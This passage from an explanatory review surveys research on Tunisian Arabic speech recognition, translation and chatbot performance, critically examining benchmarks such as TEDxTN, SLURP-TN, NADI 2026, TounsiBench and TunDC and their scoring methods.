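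Bougares and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the talks. The best was w2v-BERT 2.0, a speech model from Meta, with a word error rate of 21.37%. Fine-tuning cut the error rate of Whisper large v3 from 94.00% to 25.19%. The smallest Whisper model they fine-tuned, with less than a sixth as many parameters, reached 27.78%, still far lower than the large model's rate before fine-tuning.

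The best system got 21.31% of the words wrong in mixed segments, 24.16% in purely Tunisian ones and 13.93% in those entirely in French or English. Some of the errors in mixed segments were correct words in the wrong script. For example, the system wrote *fumoir* in Arabic letters, and it wrote *circulation* ("traffic") in Latin letters where the reference had Arabic ones. Switching languages may therefore not be the main difficulty for a model trained on mixed speech.

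Translating Tunisian speech directly into English text avoids the spelling problem because the system doesn't have to produce a Tunisian transcript. Bougares and colleagues scored this with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised Whisper large v3's score from 13.95 to 25.68, a large gain. BLEU has a problem similar to the spelling one, though, because it penalises a good translation that uses different words from the human one.

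Researchers had worked on this task for several years before TEDxTN, mostly with phone calls. In 2022, the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) ran a shared task on translating Tunisian speech into English. It gave the teams 160 hours of transcribed calls and about 200,000 lines of translation. *ON-TRAC Consortium Systems for the IWSLT 2022 Dialect and Low-resource Speech Translation* (2022) puts the full collection at 383 hours, with transcripts that follow the conventional Tunisian orthography.

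Phone calls are hard to recognise because the sound quality is poor and speakers often hesitate. Ben Abdallah and colleagues got 38.86% of the words wrong on this data, compared with 41.5% for the best earlier system they found. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *IWSLT 2022-2023 Shared Task Training, Development and Test Set* (2025) contains 210 hours of the calls, 175 of them translated, along with the official test recordings for future comparisons.

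### Voice commands

A voice assistant needs to work out what a speaker wants, which a transcript alone does not provide. In *SLURP-TN*, Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this by having 55 Tunisians from 18 regions translate commands from the English dataset SLURP and read the translations aloud. The speakers phrased each command as they would naturally say it and replaced foreign names and places with Tunisian ones. For example, "Six am alarm please" became a Tunisian sentence with one French word, *alarme*. The dataset has 4,165 sentences, about five hours of speech, and between 53% and 58% of the sentences in each part mix languages.

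A recogniser trained on one kind of speech can do badly on another. In the SLURP-TN baselines, w2v-BERT 2.0 fine-tuned on the TEDxTN talks had a word error rate of 59.5% on the commands, nearly three times the rate Bougares and colleagues got on talks with the same pretrained model. Further fine-tuning on SLURP-TN lowered the rate to 33.6%. Whisper large v3 had an error rate of 79.7% without fine-tuning, 67.3% after fine-tuning on the talks, and 40.4% after fine-tuning on both the talks and the commands.

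Elleuch and colleagues also found that Whisper as released tended to write French words in Arabic letters and sometimes turned Tunisian sentences into Modern Standard Arabic. After training on the talks, w2v-BERT mixed Arabic and Latin letters within a single word. Some of this mixing may come from TEDxTN, whose transcripts join Arabic prefixes to French words in the same way.

To understand a command, the system has to label its useful parts, such as a time or a place. The best model, SENSE, got 44.1% of the labels wrong on clean recordings, and 59.0% when the words inside the label also had to match. w2v-BERT made fewer transcription errors than SENSE but more labelling errors (53.2%). A developer who chose between them by word error rate alone would therefore pick the worse one for a voice assistant.

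The NADI shared task, which had earlier supplied tweets for TunBERT's dialect test, adopted SLURP-TN in 2026. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026), in *NADI 2026*, report results on 989 new commands. Four of the seven subjects, including music and cooking, were absent from the training data. The best team identified the speaker's intention 75.7% of the time. Labelling was much less accurate, with the best system getting 59.5% of the labels wrong, and 94.2% when the words had to match too. A single different letter makes a match fail, so variable spelling inflates the last figure, but the task is clearly far from solved.

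### The same recogniser on different tests

Whisper large v3 without any Tunisian training has served as a baseline in several studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves:

| Test | Kind of Tunisian speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bulbul | sentences read aloud in a neutral style | 48.4% |
| SLURP-TN | voice commands | 79.7% |
| TEDxTN | public talks | 94.0% |
| Arab Voices | a mixture of existing datasets | 111.9% |

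The easiest test, from *Bulbul* (Ashraf, Alansari and colleagues, 2026), is also the least like ordinary conversation. Volunteers read aloud, with little background noise, in a variety that avoids very local words and leans towards Modern Standard Arabic. When Tunisians read actual Standard Arabic, Whisper's error rate was only 24.1%. This suggests that the dialect causes more of the difficulty than accent does, although the Standard Arabic sample has just 22 recordings.

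*Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as released, and the best still got 74.31% of the Tunisian words wrong. It also found that Whisper sometimes keeps producing text when it should stop, which can push the error rate above 100%. Error rates for Tunisian speech recognition range from about 10% to 110% depending on the test and the training, so a single figure can mislead.

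### The 2026 recognisers

The strongest recent results on mixed speech come from another part of NADI 2026. The organisers collected 1 hour and 50 minutes of new test recordings from talks and podcasts, more than four times the length of TunSwitch's mixed-speech test set.

| Team | Word error rate | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Abjad AI | 14.41% | fine-tuned an Arabic recogniser from the company Cohere and averaged five versions |
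| Itgan | 14.49% | trained small add-ons to Whisper large v3 |
| Thakaa | 14.53% | combined ten recognisers by vote |
| KAND CA | 15.21% | fine-tuned a Whisper already adapted to Arabic dialects |
| NAMAA | 16.98% | adapted a Tunisian version of Whisper |
| Baseline | 88.60% | Whisper large v3 as released |

The top three are too close for their order to mean much. Itgan's result is perhaps the most useful for a small team, because Itgan used no outside data and trained only 57.7 million parameters, 3.6% of the model. Abjad AI added synthetic Tunisian speech and nine hours each of French and English. Thakaa's extra data included SLURP-TN recordings and *TuniFra*, by Choux, Avila and colleagues. *TuniFra* has 15 hours of Tunisian speech with French translations.

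A 4-gram language model like TunSwitch's cut errors by about a fifth for some of Thakaa's recognisers. KAND CA trained language models to correct its finished transcripts, but every one made them worse. The worst, built on a small chatbot-type model, raised the error rate by 5.9 percentage points.

The fall in error rate from TunSwitch's 29.47% to 14.41% is hard to explain without better recognition, even though the two systems were tested on different recordings. Whisper large v3 does similarly badly on both tests, with error rates of 93.8% in LinTO's evaluation and 88.6% here, so the new recordings are probably not far easier. This comparison is weak evidence because many of Whisper's errors come from choosing the wrong script or the wrong kind of Arabic.

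Some of the improvement may instead come from learning how the annotators spell. Itgan trained on transcripts cleaned exactly as the organisers cleaned them for scoring. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues checked one source of spelling variation, the hamza, a small mark for a catch in the throat that writers often leave off. Ignoring differences in hamza lowered the top five teams' error rates by only about 0.3 points and left the ranking unchanged. They call this a lower bound on the effect of spelling, because spellings also differ in other ways. Nobody has yet repeated TunSwitch's human check on these newer systems, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors a Tunisian reader would notice.

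## How well chatbots and fine-tuned models handle Tunisian Arabic

Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from text in many languages and can attempt a task without fine-tuning. How well they handle Tunisian Arabic depends on the alphabet and the task. In one test published in November 2025, the best model answered mostly in Tunisian when the questions were in Arabic letters. In another published that month, no model identified the sentiment of more than 60 out of 100 Arabizi comments.

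### TounsiBench

In *TounsiBench*, Ben Hassine, Arrak and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 744 instructions in Tunisian Arabic. They collected 417 by asking 48 native speakers what they would normally type to a chatbot, and translated the other 327 from an existing collection. One instruction was a question about whether the spice mix ras el hanout can go into couscous with beef. Every prompt ended with a request to answer in Tunisian.

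Ten models make 45 possible pairs. For each pair of models, three of the researchers compared 20 pairs of answers, 900 in all, and decided which answer was better in quality, correctness and relevance. They could also call a tie or say that both answers were bad. Separately, they scored each answer 0 if it contained no Tunisian, 1 if it contained some and 2 if it was entirely in Tunisian. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged every possible comparison, 33,480 in total.

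| Model | Use of Tunisian, judged by people | Use of Tunisian, judged by GPT-4o | Quality rating, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 1.95 | −483 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.68 | 1.87 | −582 |
| GPT-4 | 1.24 | 1.60 | −966 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.15 | 1.00 | −958 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.13 | 1.41 | −1,154 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.96 | 0.77 | −1,285 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | −946 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.56 | −1,263 |
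| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.41 | 0.57 | −1,281 |
| Jais-13B | 0.36 | 0.06 | −1,170 |

GPT-4o averaged 1.80, which means that at least four in five of its answers were entirely in Tunisian. Jais-13B came last even though it was built specifically for Arabic. It averaged 0.36, so at least 64% of its answers contained no Tunisian. Arabic-centred models of that generation concentrated on Modern Standard Arabic and English, so a model can be good at Arabic and still be of little use to someone who wants a reply in dialect. Of the 180 Mixtral answers that people checked, 30 were not in any form of Arabic.

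A model that scores low may still be able to write Tunisian. In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on eight varieties of dialectal Arabic and found that they understood dialect better than they produced it. The models were fluent enough in dialect but tended not to write in it, and the training that turns a language model into a chatbot may strengthen this tendency. A few examples in the prompt could overcome it. Ben Hassine and colleagues gave their models an instruction rather than examples, so some of those models might do better with a different prompt.

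TounsiBench covers only Arabic script, so it says nothing about Arabizi.

### Why every rating is negative

The quality ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each model has a rating $R$, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a comparison:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the comparison, model A's rating changes by $32(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two models have equal ratings and one wins, 16 points move from the loser to the winner. An upset moves more points than an expected win, but the total stays the same.

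Ben Hassine and colleagues added a penalty that breaks this rule. When the judge calls both answers bad, each model loses 16 points and no model gains them. The ten quality ratings add up to −10,088. If every model started at 1,500, a common choice in Elo systems, the total has fallen by 25,088 points from 15,000, which is exactly 784 penalties of 32 points. The same calculation also gives whole numbers of penalties for correctness (1,858) and relevance (1,154), so the assumed starting value is very likely right.

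GPT-4o therefore called both answers bad in only 2.3% of comparisons. The ratings are negative because there were so many comparisons, not because the answers were terrible. With the same share of penalties over 900 comparisons, the average rating would have been about 1,430.

Small gaps between ratings don't mean much either. Aya, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4 are within 21 points of each other, while a single win between two equally rated models puts them 32 points apart. People ranked Aya sixth for quality, but GPT-4o's final ranking places it third.

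### A good ranking from unreliable verdicts

Ben Hassine and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the judge because its rankings came closest to human rankings. For use of Tunisian, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. On single answers, however, its agreement with people was only 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both figures can be right, because mistakes on individual answers can cancel out in a model's average. Suppose people decide that eight of one model's ten answers are in Tunisian, but only three of another's. If GPT-4o also counts eight and three but picks partly different answers, it will rank the models correctly while getting many individual answers wrong. It is therefore reasonable to use GPT-4o to rank models whose scores are far apart, but not to check whether a particular reply is in Tunisian.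 In one case it gave full marks to an answer that mixed Standard Arabic with other dialects.

The three annotators did not agree with each other very well either, even after discussing their disagreements. They reached between 0.41 and 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, depending on the criterion. A single person then judged each of the remaining comparisons.

Ben Hassine and colleagues conclude that language models systematically overestimate how well other models write Tunisian, but in the table GPT-4o did this consistently only for OpenAI's models. It scored all four of them 0.15 to 0.36 points higher than people did, and scored four of the other six models lower. It may favour writing that resembles its own. In the 900 comparisons, it also chose its own answer as the better one 161 times, while people chose it 134 times. GPT-4o may also be biased towards longer answers,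 which it preferred 64% of the time, compared with 45% for people. People also ranked GPT-4o first, so its top position doesn't depend on these possible biases, but a judge model from another company might have ranked the middle of the table differently.

### One hundred comments in Arabizi

*How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (Mahdi, 2025) tested seven models on Arabizi, which TounsiBench left out. Mahdi, an engineering student in Tunis, collected 100 recent Arabizi comments from social media, avoiding published datasets that the models might have seen in training. He wrote out each comment in Arabic letters, translated it into English and labelled it positive, negative or neutral. The models then attempted the same three tasks.

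| Model | Character error rate, transliteration | METEOR, translation | Accuracy, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Grok 3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.29 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 | 3.16 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Gemini's transliterations had about three wrong letters per comment, and some of those were probably acceptable alternative spellings. Because added letters count as errors, Qwen's error rate of 3.16 means its outputs were on average at least three times as long as the correct answers. Mahdi blames a lack of dialect in Qwen's training data. But Qwen may have added explanations or alternatives to its answers, which would mean it failed to follow the instruction, not necessarily that it couldn't read Arabizi. Mahdi published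 the raw outputs, so this would be easy to check.

METEOR, the translation score in the table, compares a translation with a human one and counts synonyms and related word forms as matches. Gemini had clearly the highest METEOR score. On BLEU, which counts only exact matches, no model scored above 0.12 out of 1, partly because the comments are so short. *Fesh takra?* ("What are you studying?") is only four words in English, so a translation that differs by one word can lose most of its matches.

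Sentiment was the weakest result, since labelling every comment positive would already have given an accuracy of 0.37. The ranking is also uncertain. With 100 comments, the standard error of GPT-4o mini's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

so its accuracy on a larger set of similar comments could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70. Its lead over Claude is two comments. Mahdi himself calls the results indicative and not statistically conclusive.

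This calculation leaves out the uncertainty from having only one annotator. Mahdi translates *Wallah chay yedaoekh* as "I swear, this is mind blowing" and labels it negative. Without the context, a second annotator could easily have labeled it positive.

The paper's macro F1 scores are too low. GPT-4o mini's F1 scores for the three classes are 0.69, 0.54 and 0.56, which average 0.60, but the paper gives 0.45, which is the sum divided by four instead of three. The scores for the other six models have the same error. One comment may have a misspelled or missing label, which the scoring program would have treated as a fourth class with an F1 of zero. This is a likely explanation because the reported class shares of 37%, 35% and 27% add up to only 99%.

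### What fine-tuning achieves

TunDC, a 2026 dataset by Boulahia and Mars, has 20,044 Facebook and YouTube comments labelled positive or negative. About 69% are in Arabic letters, 28% in Latin letters and 3% in both. Boulahia and Mars used the dataset to fine-tune a much smaller model, an Arabic version of BERT with 111 million parameters. Its accuracy on the 3,007 test comments was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a support vector machine, an older and simpler type of classifier. The 0.84 that Boulahia and Mars report is its accuracy on the training comments.

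The average hides a large difference between scripts:

| Script | Errors, all comments | Errors, positive | Errors, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.4% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
| Mixed | 17.4% | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| Latin | 25.9% | 12.2% | 41.7% |

A company using this model to find complaints would miss about four in ten of those written in Latin letters. Boulahia and Mars attribute this to how the model splits text into tokens, the pieces it processes. Its tokenizer was designed for Arabic script, so it keeps many words in that script whole but breaks the Arabizi word *na9es* ("reduce") into *n*, *a*, *9* and *es*, which carry little meaning on their own.

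Tokenization cannot be the whole explanation, because the tokenizer breaks up positive Arabizi comments too, and the model got only 12.2% of those wrong, about the same as for negative comments in Arabic letters. The training data may have contributed. In TunDC, 54% of the Latin-letter comments are positive, compared with 42% of the Arabic-letter ones, so a model trained on it may lean towards "positive" for Latin-letter comments it can't interpret. Boulahia and Mars also found sarcasm and switches into French among the negative comments that the model got wrong.

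GPT-4o mini, a very different model, also had trouble recognising negative Arabizi in Mahdi's results. Its precision and F1 for negative comments imply that it found only 17 of the 35.

The dataset is also easier than real social media. Three people labelled each comment, and Boulahia and Mars dropped it if any of them was unsure, which often happened with sarcasm, quotations and mixed feelings. This helps explain the almost perfect agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.97). Boulahia and Mars did not measure how these exclusions affected accuracy, but they collected about 24,000 comments and can have dropped at most about 4,000 as unclear. If they dropped all 4,000 for that reason, and the model would have labelled only half of them correctly, including them would lower its accuracy from 83% to about 78%. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the 4,000 were removed as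 duplicates, offensive comments or text in Standard Arabic.

Boulahia and Mars say that balancing sentiment and script between the training and test sets raised accuracy by about 8%. This is also hard to believe, because a random split of 20,000 comments would already be very nearly balanced, so something else must have changed as well.

TunDC's 0.84 and Mahdi's 0.60 come from tests too different to show whether fine-tuning beats chatbots. The fine-tuned model had two labels to choose from, was trained on 17,000 similar comments and was tested mostly on Arabic script, while the chatbots had three labels, no training examples and only Arabizi. The fine-tuned model's 74% accuracy on Latin-letter comments alone is a closer comparison, but a fair one would require running both kinds of model on the same comments.

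To study some of the difficult cases, Torjmen and Haddar (2026) labelled 3,100 Tunisian comments for sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and topic in *TDMulti*, and paired each with a Standard Arabic equivalent. Their best model uses both versions of a comment, and its advantage was clearest on sarcasm and hate speech.

### Newer models and wider benchmarks

Newer models have replaced the ones in both 2025 tests, so the scores above reflect that period. The most relevant successor among Arabic-centred models is Jais 2, which has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Jais 2*, the Jais Team (2026) included Tunisian in the training for translation and dialect identification, but used only Moroccan and Egyptian for general instructions in dialect, which matter more for a chatbot. A more direct way to fill this gap is to continue pretraining a model on Tunisian text, as developers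 have done with an earlier Jais model and text from the French software company Linagora.

The Jais Team tested translation with MADAR, whose sentences are mostly travel phrases, and FLORES, a test set for many languages. These are the BLEU scores for Tunisian, this time out of 100:

| Model | Tunisian to English, MADAR | Tunisian to English, FLORES | English to Tunisian, MADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
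| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2 | 37.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 7.3 |
| Jais 2 70B | 23.9 | 35.5 | 8.9 |
| Jais 2 8B | 15.3 | 30.9 | 13.5 |

Jais 2 looks competitive on FLORES but weak on MADAR. GPT-5 scored 36.1 when translating the Tunisian in FLORES into Standard Arabic but only 9.6 on MADAR, so the FLORES text is probably much closer to Standard Arabic, and MADAR is likely the better guide to everyday speech. On MADAR, all four models scored lower when translating into Tunisian, and all but the smaller Jais 2 scored far lower, partly because BLEU penalises any spelling that differs from the reference. The Jais models scored highest in that direction, but they had trained on other MADAR sentences and may have learned their spelling.

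In dialect identification, the models chose from five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The larger Jais 2 recognised Tunisian in 70% of the MADAR sentences and 53% of tweets. The smaller one recognised it in 31% of the MADAR sentences and 21.5% of tweets, so on tweets it was barely better than guessing.

Benchmarks that cover several dialects often leave out Tunisian. For *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had translators put 3,135 exam-style questions into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. The 19 models they tested did worse in the dialects than in Standard Arabic. Moroccan, the closest of the five to Tunisian, shared the fewest words with Standard Arabic. Of the earlier benchmarks they review, AraDiCE and JEEM also leave out Tunisian, while PALM covers all 22 Arab countries.

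### Token costs and the pull towards French

Even a model that understands Tunisian may cost more to use in Tunisian than in English. Companies often charge for language models by the token, and a model can only take in a limited number of tokens at once. In *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, Boisnard (2026) compared parallel sentences and found that Standard Arabic and North African dialects needed more tokens than English, from 1.6 times as many with OpenAI's tokenizer to nearly four times as many with Mistral's.

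The dialect text in this comparison was Moroccan, so the figures are only a rough guide to Tunisian and an even rougher one to Tunisian Arabizi, where French words may split into fewer pieces and words with digits into more. TunDC's Arabic tokenizer split one six-word Arabizi comment into 16 pieces, but commercial chatbots use other tokenizers and might produce fewer.

Mahdi argues that weak support for Tunisian will push Tunisians towards French or English when they use AI, and that younger people may gradually become more comfortable in those languages than in their own. The first claim is plausible, since many Tunisians already speak French and would have little reason to put up with worse answers in Tunisian. But he offers no data on which languages people use with chatbots, or on whether they switch after a bad reply. TounsiBench doesn't provide this data either, because its researchers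 asked people for instructions in Tunisian.

Two findings also give reason to doubt the longer-term prediction. Robinson and colleagues found that models understand dialect better than they write it, so people could keep typing in Tunisian and put up with replies in Standard Arabic. And on the forum that Karen McNeil studied, Tunisian had been growing more common in writing relative to Standard Arabic, although that was before chatbots became common. A much better test would be to compare the languages in which Tunisians write to chatbots before and after a model improves at Tunisian.
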